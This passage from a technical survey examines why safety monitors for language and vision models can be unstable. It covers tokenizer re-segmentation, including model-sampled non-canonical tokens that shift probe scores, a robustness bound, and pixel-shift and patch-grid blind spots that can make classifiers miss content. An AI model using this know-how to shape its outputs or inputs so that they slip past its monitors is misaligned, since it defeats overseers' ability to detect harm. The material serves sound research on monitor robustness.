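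Most current tokenizers also keep ripples from spreading far by splitting text at spaces and punctuation before they merge anything. This works less well for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, and for program code with the spaces removed. Jiang and Gong note that Code Llama's tokenizer has no such splitting step. According to Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's splitting rules treat possessives inconsistently. They separate the possessive ending in "OpenAI's system", but in "OpenAI Inc.'s system" they group the apostrophe with the full stop.

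In ordinary English, an inserted character usually changes the tokens of one or two words, but it can also change activations beyond those words. In a language model that processes text from left to right, attention can carry information from the changed tokens to every later token, so a probe on the last token may give a different score even though that token is the same.

### Same characters or different characters

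People who discuss tokenization and safety often conflate two kinds of change. Re-cutting a text splits the same characters into different tokens. Editing a text changes the characters, for example by adding a typo or a space, and the tokenizer then splits the new string in its canonical way.

If a monitor misses a harmful message after an edit, the cause may be the changed spelling rather than the new segmentation, because a monitor can fail on unfamiliar spelling however the tokenizer cuts it. Training data includes ordinary typos and the tokens they produce, but never normally spelled text split into unusual tokens. A monitor that handles one kind of change may therefore still fail on the other.

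A user who submits only text can edit it but cannot choose how a given text is cut into tokens, while someone who runs an open model can feed it any tokens. Software can also change the cuts by accident if it tokenizes parts of a prompt separately and joins the token lists. For example, if a tokenizer merges *a* + *a* into one token, tokenizing each *a* separately leaves two tokens, while tokenizing the joined text *aa* produces one.

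The third source of re-cut text is the model itself. A language model writes by sampling one token at a time, and every token in the vocabulary has at least a tiny chance of being drawn, so the model can spell a word in pieces that the encoder would never produce. Vieira and colleagues define the canonicality rate Z as the probability that a sampled text is entirely canonical. They prove that ruling out non-canonical texts improves a model's fit to real text by exactly −log₂ Z bits per text. For Llama 3.1 8B they measured an improvement of 1.4 bits, which implies that Z is about 0.38 and that about six in ten texts sampled from the model contain at least one non-canonical stretch.

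This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because one non-canonical pair of adjacent tokens among hundreds is enough to make a whole text non-canonical. The fast test that Vieira and colleagues use also misjudges some pairs, because it ignores the splitting step. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally write canonical tokens, even in reply to non-canonical input.

Even so, the two kinds of monitor can receive different versions of the same reply. If the model writes *revolution* in four pieces, a guard classifier that receives the decoded text re-encodes it into the canonical tokens, but a probe that runs during generation reads activations from the four pieces. If the service stores the reply as text and returns it to the model on the next turn, the model processes the canonical tokens, and the probe may score the same words differently. Developers who train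 a probe on stored transcripts can expect a similar mismatch, because the transcripts contain only canonical segmentations while live output sometimes contains others.

### A bound on how far the output can move

Steger and colleagues derive a limit on how much a re-cut text can change a network's output. They consider an attacker who may choose any segmentation within k token edits of the original, and take the largest resulting change in output, averaged over texts. Their theorem states that this is at most

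γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k.

Here W is the embedding matrix, ‖W‖ measures how much it can stretch a vector, and d is the number of values in each embedding. C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights of the attention layer and the layers after it.

The square root comes from measuring how far the edits move the input. If each token is a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for that token, replacing the token moves the 1 to another row. The old and new columns then differ by a vector of length √(1² + 1²) = √2, and if k columns change, the total difference has length √(2k). The embedding matrix and the rest of the network can stretch this difference by no more than the other factors in the formula. Four times as many edits therefore double the limit.

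The theorem assumes embeddings that stay within a fixed range, activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, and a transformer with one layer. The large models used as monitors have dozens of layers. The proof also treats each edit as replacing one token with another. That fits a change from *T* and *hing* to *Th* and *ing*, but splitting *revolution* into four tokens moves every later token three places along, which can change many more columns than the proof accounts for. In the proof, C₁ also includes the number of tokens as a factor, which the theorem as stated omits. With that factor restored, the limit grows with both the length of the text and the number of edits.

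Even a flawless upper bound would show only what cannot happen. Suppose a harmful message scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A proof that no segmentation can move its score by more than 0.3 would rule out a miss, but a bound of 50 would be useless because scores between 0 and 1 cannot move by more than 1. Bounds that multiply the norms of weight matrices tend to be very loose, because they assume that every layer amplifies the difference as much as it can. A large γ is therefore not evidence that a harmful message has a segmentation the monitor misses.

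The formula also doesn't show that training on varied segmentations makes a model more robust. Training affects the formula only through the size of the weights, and the theorem doesn't show that varied segmentations make the weights smaller. Steger and colleagues suggest that such training does improve robustness, but the support for this comes from their experiments.

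## Image models when the picture moves by a few pixels

Sampling theory predicts that an image model's features change with the image's position relative to the sampling grid, but it leaves open whether the model's answers change too. Researchers test this by moving photographs a few pixels and comparing the outputs. The results depend heavily on how they move the photographs and which outputs they compare.

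### Circular and realistic shifts

Most proofs assume circular shifts, which wrap the picture around its edges, but no camera produces them. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters on the opposite side. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by cropping. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to a 224 by 224 square, and shifted the crop's position by one pixel or more.

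The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. It included only photographs whose main object stays inside every possible crop, so a changed output can't result from the object sliding out of view.

They counted failures in two ways:

consistency = E_{I,Δ}[f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))]

worst-case robustness = E_I[min_Δ (f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)))]

T(I, Δ) is the image I moved by Δ, f is the output, and E is an average. The comparison is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Consistency averages this value over images and random shifts. Worst-case robustness, which Shifman and Weiss call adversarial robustness, counts an image as a success only if no allowed shift changes the output.

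They also compared two kinds of output: the label, such as "golf ball", and the representation, a vector of typically 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before it assigns a label. Almost any shift changes some of these numbers, so they counted the representation as changed only if the shift altered which of 1,300 other photographs from the same category had the closest vector.

### What one pixel does

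The table gives the percentage of cases in which the output stayed the same after a realistic shift of one pixel. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures, and OpenCLIP learned from two billion captioned pictures. The others are convolutional networks. The last is a version of ConvNeXt-T that Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt to prevent aliasing.

| Model | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift |
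|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 46.3 | 94.5 | 86.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83.1 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 82.0 | 57.0 | 94.4 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 84.8 | 62.4 | 97.6 | 93.5 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 96.5 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 97.3 |

More than a third of the photographs have at least one one-pixel shift that changes their nearest neighbour in DINOv2's representation space, but only about one in fifteen has a shift that changes its label.

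Part of this gap comes from how it is measured. The 1,300 candidates all belong to one category and many look alike, so a small movement of the vector can change which one is nearest. The label changes only if the vector crosses a boundary between categories. A new nearest neighbour shows that the shift disturbed fine distinctions, but DINOv2 may still represent the object as a golf ball.

This matters for activation probes because they read representations. A probe for a broad category that the encoder learned well may be nearly as stable as a label. A probe that separates similar pictures, such as real guns and toy guns, relies on the finer distinctions that a shift disturbs. Shifman and Weiss also warn that a classifier whose labels are stable on one task may still compute unstable representations of other images, especially those unlike its training data.

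Most of the label changes occur in a minority of photographs, presumably those near a boundary between categories. A one-pixel shift can go in eight directions, counting diagonals. If each direction independently had DINOv2's 2.4% chance of changing the label, about 18% of photographs would change label under at least one shift. The measured share is only 6.5%.

Allowing larger shifts widens the gap between the average and the worst case. When shifts can be up to nine pixels, the chance that a random shift changes DINOv2's label rises from 2.4% to 4.1%, while the share of photographs with at least one shift that changes the label rises from 6.5% to 15.8%. The nearest neighbour stays the same under all of these shifts for only 26.9% of photographs.

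### Letting the content choose the crop

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their software scores every smaller square inside the image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. The score depends only on the pixels in the square, so it stays the same wherever the square lies in the frame. If the same square scores highest before and after a shift, the network receives the same pixels in the same position relative to its grid.

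The selected square doesn't need to contain the object. One scoring rule multiplies the pixels by a fixed list of random numbers, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after a division. This is useless for finding objects, but it always gives the same score for the same pixels.

The guarantee comes from counting squares. An image n pixels wide has n − k + 1 positions along each side for a square k pixels wide. With n = 224 and k = 140, that is 85. If the image can move up to Δ pixels in any direction, the squares that appear in at least one version fill a block of 85 + 2Δ positions per side. Those that appear in every version fill a block of 85 − 2Δ. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger block, it lies in the shared one with probability

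((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For one pixel this is (83/87)², or 91%, and for nine pixels it is 42%. The measured results are better because the network often gives the same output for two different squares. With crop selection, DINOv2's nearest neighbour stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift in about 95% of cases, up from 62%, and its label stayed the same in almost 99%.

Accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring rule. ConvNeXt-T lost about five points. Smaller squares improve the guarantee but show the network less of the picture. A square of 140 by 140 pixels covers 39% of a 224-pixel image. That may be enough to name the main object in a photograph, but a safety monitor that reads one such square would miss harmful text in a corner unless it also read squares covering the rest of the image.

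For circular shifts, Shifman and Weiss add squares that wrap around the edges. Shifting the image then leaves the full set of squares unchanged, so the method always selects the same one and consistency is 100%. DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 83.9%. Both versions of the method handle only whole-pixel shifts.

### Repairing the network itself

Crop selection fixes the grid phase, the position and the border all at once, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the failures. Repairs inside the network are more specific. If removing the dependence on the grid makes the answers stable, the grid was probably the cause.

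The simplest repair is adaptive polyphase sampling, which Chaman and Dokmanić devised for convolutional networks. It keeps the values at either the even or the odd places, whichever have the larger sum of squares, instead of always keeping those at even places. The signal 1, 0, 1, 0 then gives 1, 1 both before and after a shift of one place.

Ding and colleagues adapted this to vision transformers. Their software moves the image before cutting it into patches, so that the strongest set of evenly spaced pixels falls on the patch corners. A circular shift then changes the patches' positions but not their contents. They also replaced the position vectors with a small convolution that wraps around the edges. In the small vision transformer, these changes raised consistency from 86.6% to 100% and accuracy from 75.5% to 76.4%.

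The unrepaired network's average accuracy hid its instability. Random shifts of up to 15 pixels reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 75.0%, even though a shift changed more than 13% of the network's predictions. Many of those changes must have turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones. When Ding and colleagues instead took the worst of 30 shifts for each image, accuracy fell to 53.8%. The repaired network stayed at 76.2% in the same test.

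Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested a similar repair on four transformer designs, including Swin, under both circular and realistic shifts. Their software cuts the image at every possible offset, embeds each version, and keeps the one with the highest score on a measure that does not depend on position. They repaired the attention windows, patch merging and position encoding similarly.

On ImageNet, consistency under circular shifts rose from between 87% and 90% to practically 100%. Under realistic shifts it rose much less:

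| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| SwinV2-T | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| CvT-13 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MViTv2-T | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The failures that remain after the repair could still come from the grid, because the repair itself depends on the border. New pixels at the edge change the scores of all the offsets, so a different offset can win, and the software then cuts the whole picture differently. So we can't conclude that the grid explains only a small part of the realistic failures and the changing border explains the rest.

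The repaired models processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second. An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, shows that patch cutting is only one cause of the inconsistency. Swin-T was 83.3% consistent without any repairs, 96.3% with every repair except the one to patch cutting, and 94.6% with every repair except the one to patch merging. In Swin, patch merging, which produces the coarser grids deeper in the network, therefore matters at least as much as patch cutting.

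### Preventing aliasing instead of choosing a phase

The Alias-Free ViT, which Michaeli and Soudry published in October 2025, shrinks the image gradually, with a blur at each step, instead of choosing among offsets. It also uses attention that compares channels rather than tokens. A channel is the list of values that one entry of the token vector takes across the image. The model multiplies two channels place by place and adds up the products over the whole image. When the picture moves, both channels move together, so the total stays the same, even for a shift of half a pixel.

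The experiment used three versions of a small transformer called XCiT, trained on ImageNet and tested with circular shifts. The worst-case rows come from testing 169 shifts per image, either up to six pixels each way in whole-pixel steps or up to three pixels each way in half-pixel steps.

| | Original | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Consistency, whole pixels (%) | 91.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
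| Consistency, half pixels (%) | 89.8 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Accuracy at worst whole-pixel shift (%) | 70.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Accuracy at worst half-pixel shift (%) | 71.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Training time (hours) | 69 | 98 | 487 |

Adaptive sampling works perfectly for whole-pixel shifts but not for half-pixel shifts, which produce new values instead of rearranging the old ones. This matters in practice because resizing an image usually turns a whole-pixel shift into a fractional one. The alias-free version handles both kinds of shift with almost no loss of accuracy, but it took seven times as long to train as the original. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the extra time to the Fourier transforms that remove high frequencies.

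The alias-free model also did best under realistic shifts. When Michaeli and Soudry moved the crop by up to six pixels, it had the highest worst-case accuracy of all the models they compared, including Swin and a plain vision transformer more than three times its size. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy. But for shifts of at most one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, it surprisingly beat both Swin and the original XCiT.

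Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel results support the view that aliasing causes many realistic failures. The worst one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour for 40.8% of photographs in ConvNeXt-T but only 10.2% in its alias-free version. It changed the label for 10.2% of photographs in the first network and 2.7% in the second. The two networks differ somewhat in accuracy, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But border content changed equally for both, so it can't easily explain drops of about three-quarters.

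### Averaging over grid phases

A developer who can't retrain a network can run it several times with the image at different positions relative to the patch grid and average the results. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) applies this to tasks that need an answer for every pixel, such as marking which parts of a street scene are road. For each run, the method pads the image with a mirrored border, shifts it relative to the grid, runs the network, and shifts the output back to line up with the original pixels.

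The disagreement between phases at a pixel p is then

σ²(p) = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Fₖ(p) − F̄(p)‖²,

where K is the number of phases, Fₖ(p) is the feature vector at p under phase k, and F̄(p) is the average of those vectors. If the features at p did not depend on the phase, this variance would be zero.

Ercan's standard method uses four phases, with offsets of zero or half a patch in each direction:

(0, 0), (0, P/2), (P/2, 0), (P/2, P/2).

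The method averages the network's raw scores for each pixel over the four runs. In the main segmentation tests, using DINOv2 and the newer DINOv3, this added between 0.8 and 1.4 points on a 0-to-100 measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. On a task that involves matching the same spot in two photographs, DINOv3 gained 1.0 point and DINOv2 gained 3.8. DINOv2 also had higher phase variance on that task, at 0.000140 compared with 0.000082 for DINOv3.

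Averaging several runs often helps for reasons unrelated to patches, so Ercan compared the method with ordinary shift averaging. These are the results for DINOv3 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes:

| Method | Runs | Score | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 52.90 | 21 |
| Random shifts smaller than a patch | 4 | 53.00 | 84 |
| Whole-pixel shifts | 4 | 53.22 | 83 |
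| Four evenly spaced phases | 4 | 53.53 | 88 |
| Sixteen phases | 16 | 53.58 | 347 |

Spacing the phases evenly gained 0.31 points over the best ordinary method with the same number of runs. This is only part of the effect of grid phase, because ordinary shifts change the phase too. The total gain was 0.63 points, but some of that may come from averaging itself. Both gains are small, and Ercan gives no error bars to show whether a difference of 0.3 points is reliable.

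The result depends heavily on when the averaging happens. When Ercan averaged the patch embeddings of the four phases and ran the transformer once on the result, a DINOv3 model's Cityscapes score fell from 51.9 to 44.5. Because patch embedding is linear, this is equivalent to blending four shifted copies of the picture, which blurs it. The network does poorly on the blurred picture even though it does well on each phase separately.

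Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on classification in *PPOM*. They used a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions, with 16-pixel patches. Four published prompt-tuning methods had already adapted it to 11 datasets by training a few added vectors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *PPOM* runs each adapted model on nine views of a picture: the original and copies moved eight pixels horizontally, vertically or diagonally.

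| Adapted model | One view | Nine views |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 75.07 | 75.65 |
| KgCoOp | 76.02 | 76.48 |
| PromptSRC | 77.27 | 77.82 |
| MMRL | 80.10 | 80.72 |

The scores combine accuracy on categories that the model saw during tuning with accuracy on new ones. All four models gained about half a point on average, though some scored lower on individual datasets. KgCoOp, for example, fell by 0.9 points on satellite images.

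The nine views contain only four different grid phases. The model cuts a picture in the same places whether it is moved eight pixels left or eight pixels right, because the two positions are exactly one patch apart. PPOM gives equal weight to the original view and to the horizontal, vertical and diagonal groups, so each phase counts equally. With MMRL, this weighting scored 80.72, while a plain average of all nine views scored 80.39. The difference may come from balancing the phases or from giving more weight to the original picture, which is the only view without an artificial border.

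Wang and colleagues also ran MMRL on nine identical copies and got exactly the original score. This rules out a benefit from repetition, but the result was almost certain because the model is deterministic. A comparison with shifts that ignore the patch grid would have been more informative.

A model's answer for an individual picture can depend on the phase much more than these averages suggest. In one example from Wang and colleagues, MMRL was wrong at 13 of 16 horizontal phases, while PPOM was right at all 16. They chose this picture as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

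### Models that answer questions about pictures

A safety monitor for images is more likely to resemble a vision-language model than an ImageNet classifier. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved pictures horizontally by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, using circular shifts, and asked the same question each time.

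Across the five open models tested, 4% to 8% of the shifts changed the model's answer, and 11% to 24% of the pictures had at least one shift that did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were no steadier in a smaller test on 560 images, where shifts changed 8% and 7% of their answers and affected 19% and 17% of the pictures, respectively. All these models are at least a year old, and later ones may be steadier.

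For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 12% of the shifts changed the answer to questions about writing in photographs, compared with 6% for general questions about photographs. This fits the prediction from sampling theory that fine detail suffers most, but reading may simply be a harder task. Across their tests, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were more likely to be right about pictures on which their answers did not change.

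A small shift can change a model's answer even when the model is not close to undecided. In one example, Rosenfeld and colleagues report that a shift of two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to whether a picture contains two monarch butterflies, and that the probability of "yes" changed by a large amount. A monitor that behaved this way could miss content that scores well above its threshold at other positions.

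These results don't show that the patch grid caused the changed answers. Cropping or padding the pictures by similar amounts changed answers about as often as shifting them, and all of these edits alter several things at once. The models also resize pictures before cutting them into patches. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, shrinks them to 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in a 1,024-pixel picture becomes about five pixels on its grid.

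### Separating phase from position and borders

Most shift experiments change at once the grid phase, the absolute position of the content and the border. A better design compares shifts by whole patches with shifts by part of a patch. With circular shifts, both kinds move the content and the seam where opposite edges meet, but only a shift by part of a patch changes the grid phase.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) develops a defence against adversarial noise, a faint pattern computed to make a model give wrong answers. The paper tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, on questions about text in photographs. Most shifts of the image by part of a patch made the noise much less effective and restored many correct answers. Shifts by exactly one or two patch widths helped much less.

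Sampling theory predicts this repeating pattern, which ties the effect of the noise to its alignment with the grid. But the noise was computed for one alignment, so we would expect it to work less well at others. On ordinary pictures, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable whatever the shift. Some answers may still have changed, since accuracy stays stable when about as many answers become right as become wrong.

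A patch's absolute position also affects its features, even in recent encoders. *AutoRASOR*, a 2026 paper about operating electron microscopes, tested DINOv3 for this effect on 45 microscope images. The textures in these images look much the same everywhere, so a patch's features should not reveal where it lies. Yet patches near the edge had similar features to one another, and this pattern was stronger in later layers. Researchers who move content across the picture could therefore mistake this effect for an effect of grid phase.

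A probe can learn to ignore position if its training data is varied enough. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a linear probe that uses DINOv2's features to label each part of a photograph. The probe scored 0.762 on ordinary photographs and 0.760 after a circular shift. The paper attributes this to position effects averaging out when the probe has plenty of training data, and warns that they may not average out when data is scarce. Safety probes for rare kinds of harm may have too little training data for this averaging.

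Most of these experiments use photographs whose main subject covers many patches, so a small shift leaves most of the evidence intact. The same shift can do more damage to content about the size of a single patch. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found that probes on frozen encoders recover small coloured cells less accurately when patch boundaries cut through the cells.

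## Failures tied to particular places and sizes on the patch grid

Small-shift experiments measure how often an output changes. A grid blind spot is more specific because the miss must recur whenever content falls in the same place. A clear example from 2020 is a traffic-light detector that used a convolutional network.

### A detector with a blind band

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that detects traffic lights in road scenes. The network gave a small but clearly visible light a high score in one video frame and missed it in the next. The main difference was that the light had moved slightly up or down in the picture as the car drove on.

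The cause was padding. A filter three pixels wide reaches past the edge of a feature map when it is centred on an outermost pixel, so most convolutional networks surround each map with a border of zeros. The filters respond to those zeros as if they were part of the scene. To isolate this effect, Alsallakh and colleagues fed the network an image of all zeros, which should produce flat feature maps. The first layer's maps were flat, but the second layer's had a rim one pixel wide where the values differed from the rest. The rim thickened from layer to layer, and by the eighth it was spreading inwards as visible lines.

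The detector scores 45 × 80 locations for "traffic light" and for "background". In a band near the top of the picture, the lines raised the background score and lowered the traffic light score. In one road scene, a light inside the band scored 7%, far below the threshold. Moving the scene up or down gave the same light a high score. Alsallakh and colleagues then placed a single traffic light at one location after another, mapped the scores, and found that the detector missed the light in exactly that band.

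Image size made the problem worse. With one pixel of padding on each side, a 224-pixel image is 226 pixels wide. A three-pixel filter that moves in steps of two covers only 225 of them, so it never reaches the padding on the right. In training, the filters cover padding zeros more often on the left and top than on the right and bottom, and their weights become lopsided. A 225-pixel image avoids this because the filter covers all 227 padded pixels, and it also covers the full padded width at each later halving. Retraining five ImageNet classifiers at 225 pixels raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

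Alsallakh and colleagues replaced the detector's zero padding with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the map's own values. The blind band disappeared from the score map. After retraining, average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. This metric combines how many lights the detector finds with how many of its detections are right, counting a detection as right if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. A slight regular ripple remained in the scores because the detector checks only evenly spaced locations.

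Like many safety monitors, this detector has to detect something small and score it against a threshold. Its failures are good evidence that fixed geometry can make a trained network repeatedly miss a real object. But a plain vision transformer has no padded convolutions between its layers, so a similar failure in one would need another cause.

### Copying a grid of colours

*Grid2Matrix*, published in April 2026, tests how much fine detail survives in models that answer questions about pictures. Each test image is 512 pixels square and contains an N by N grid of cells, each in one of three colours. The model receives a key that assigns a number to each colour and has to write out the grid as numbers. Because the image size is fixed, the cells get smaller as N increases.

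The table gives the percentage of cells that four commercial models copied correctly. Random guessing would get 33%.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 87.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.4 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9 | 65.6 | 41.5 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

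Two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, failed on smaller grids. Neither copied a single 9 × 9 grid without error, and both performed close to chance at 12 × 12.

To find where the information was lost, *Grid2Matrix* froze the image encoders of the two open models and trained a small probe on each encoder's output to name the colour of every cell. On 32 × 32 grids, both probes got 100% of the cells right. The encoders had kept the colour information, and the failure came later, when the rest of the model had to use it.

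The comparison favours the probes. They trained on 8,000 grids and classify each cell separately, while the full models had no practice and had to write hundreds of numbers in order without losing their place. The open models' accuracy fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, in the order of writing, which is consistent with their losing track as they wrote. The test also limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which for a 32 × 32 grid leaves two tokens per number, including commas and brackets. GPT-5-mini scored zero, well below guessing, which suggests that its replies were unusable, not just wrong.

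This result is partly reassuring for safety monitoring, because a probe on an image encoder may detect content that the full model cannot describe when asked. But the probe must be trained to detect that content, and the 32 × 32 grid is unusually easy because every cell fills exactly one patch.

### Cells that straddle patch boundaries

Both encoders cut the test image into 32 rows of 32 patches. The probes' accuracy generally falls as the cells shrink, but it has local peaks at 32 × 32 and 48 × 48 cells. Patch boundaries split fewer cells in a row of 48 than in a row of 47, which helps explain the second peak. In a row of 48 cells, every second patch boundary coincides with a cell boundary, and the other 16 each split a cell, or a third of the row. In a row of 47 cells, none of the 31 patch boundaries inside the image coincides with a cell boundary, so they split 31 cells, or about two-thirds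 of the row.

*Grid2Matrix* sorts cells into those inside a patch, those that touch a patch boundary and those that a boundary splits. Near the 64 × 64 size, the probes did best on cells inside a patch and worst on split cells. This explains why they did worse at 64 × 64 than at some nearby sizes, such as 62 × 62 and 65 × 65, even though each patch at 64 × 64 holds exactly four cells and the grids align perfectly. At 64 × 64, every cell touches two patch boundaries. At the misaligned sizes, boundaries split some cells but leave others entirely inside a patch, and the better results on those cells raise the average.

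Some of this pattern may come from the probe rather than the encoder. The encoder produces one feature vector per patch, and the probe resizes this 32 × 32 map to the size of the colour grid by blending neighbouring vectors. A cell in the middle of a patch gets that patch's vector almost unmixed, but for a typical cell in a 64 × 64 grid, only 56% of the blend comes from its own patch. The probe then applies the same classifier to every cell, with no input indicating which quarter of the patch the cell covers.

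With three colours, a probe that had only the colour counts for each patch, and predicted the most common colour for all four cells, would be right 59% of the time. The actual probes scored 69% on InternVL3.5 and 55% on Qwen3-VL. Low accuracy at this size is therefore weak evidence that the encoders lost the colours of individual cells. A probe that could read each quarter of a patch separately might recover more from the same patches.

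### Counting cells whose edges fall between patches

In a similar experiment, alignment reduced accuracy. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of randomly coloured cells and asked how many cells it had on each side. The answer was usually six. They varied the cell width in pixels and measured accuracy on 200 images at each width, repeating the experiment six times.

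A person can count six large squares at any of these sizes, but several models' accuracy dropped sharply at regular intervals:

| Model | Cell widths at which accuracy dipped (pixels) | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Qwen3-VL's patches are 16 pixels wide, so the dips occur where a cell is a whole number of patches across. GPT-4.1-mini's dips also appeared with grids of five and seven cells per side, so they are probably not specific to six-cell grids. GPT-4o showed no regular dips on the same kind of image. This would be expected if the model resizes every image to a fixed width, because the cells in a six-cell grid would then always end up the same size.

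Hu and colleagues' explanation is that counting depends on edges. The grid starts at the corner of the image, so when the cells are a whole number of patches wide, every edge between two cells falls between two patches, and each patch contains a single flat colour and no edge. At other widths, many patches contain parts of two cells, with a sharp contrast between them.

The depth of the dips is weak evidence about everyday pictures, because Hu and colleagues picked the setting at which the dips stood out. They used a palette of eight colours because the models could find shortcuts with more colours and mostly guessed with fewer.

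### Why alignment preserves colours and hides edges

Alignment helped the probes name colours but made the full models worse at counting. A row of twelve pixels, cut into patches of four, shows how both can happen. The row switches from black (0) to white (1) either between two patches or in the middle of one.

| | Step between patches | Step inside a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0000 · 1111 · 1111 | 0000 · 0011 · 1111 |
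| Average of each patch | 0, 1, 1 | 0, ½, 1 |
| Right half minus left half of each patch | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Total difference between neighbouring averages | 1 | 1 |

The patch averages match the colours exactly if the step falls between patches. Otherwise, the patch containing it averages to grey, a colour that appears nowhere in the picture. The difference between the two halves of a patch shows the edge only if the step lies inside that patch. Whether aligning the step with the patch boundaries helps therefore depends on whether the task needs the colour of each region or the line between regions.

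Patch cutting, which Hu and colleagues describe as erasing the edges, erases them only from the individual patches. The last row of the table is 1 in both cases because it compares one patch with the next. A transformer can make such comparisons through attention, so it can in principle find edges at every grid phase. The *Grid2Matrix* probes show that the necessary information can survive in practice, because the colours of all 1,024 cells determine where the colours change. The counting errors therefore look like a failure to use information that the encoder preserves.

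This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Grid2Matrix* used probes on encoders to measure alignment, with cells about the size of a patch or smaller, while Hu and colleagues tested complete models on cells two or more patches wide. A direct test would keep the cell width fixed and shift the counting grid by half a patch. If hidden edges cause the dips, this shift should restore accuracy by moving the edges to the middle of patches.

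### Weak spots that stay in the same place

In *Grid2Matrix*, the probes' errors also varied with position in the image. At 64 × 64, InternVL3.5's encoder did best near the borders and along the vertical middle line. Qwen3-VL's did well near the corners and had clumps of weak cells elsewhere. These weak spots stayed in the same places at every grid size and with any number of colours from three to ten. The blending in the probe changes with grid size, so it can't easily explain them.

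The weak spots largely come from the original encoders. Many of Qwen3-VL's weak spots were already present, in the same places, in SigLIP2, the public family of encoders it is built on. Further training by Qwen's developers made the encoder much better overall, raising the probe's accuracy on 32 × 32 grids from 75% to 100%, but did not remove all of the weak spots. The smaller and larger versions of Qwen3-VL's encoder also share most of their weak spots. Two monitors built on the same public encoder might therefore miss fine detail in the same places, even if their developers trained them separately.

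A larger encoder sometimes did worse. On 48 × 48 grids, the probe scored 82% with Qwen3-VL's 300-million-parameter encoder and 72% with its 400-million-parameter one. The larger encoder had additional weak spots along the top and bottom edges. *Grid2Matrix* suggests this may be because the encoder's designers optimized it for 14-pixel patches and later adapted it to 16-pixel ones.

### Features that reveal where a patch lies

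The position vectors that a vision transformer adds to its patches may cause fixed weak spots. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced grid-like patterns in the output of many encoders to these vectors. When they fed zeros to DINOv2, as Alsallakh and colleagues had done with their detector, the output showed much the same patterns. A version of DINOv2 trained without position vectors did not produce the patterns. In a video, the patterns mostly stayed in place while the scene moved.

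Yang and colleagues split the output for an image x into three parts:

output ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position).

Here f depends only on the content, g only on the place, and h on both together. To estimate these parts, the researchers compared features from many crops of the same picture, because f follows the content when the crop moves while g stays fixed to the frame. They then measured how strongly the features depend on position, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). DINOv2's raw features scored 0.44 and its cleaned features 0.22. Raw features scored 0.34 for DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images, and only 0.11 for CLIP.

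Cleaning the features improved tasks that need an answer for each part of the image. DINOv2's score for marking out objects in photographs rose from 83.6 to 84.8, and its success rate at locating the main object without training labels rose from 31% to 58% on one dataset. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy at classifying whole images does not reveal these patterns, so a developer who checks only that figure could miss them.

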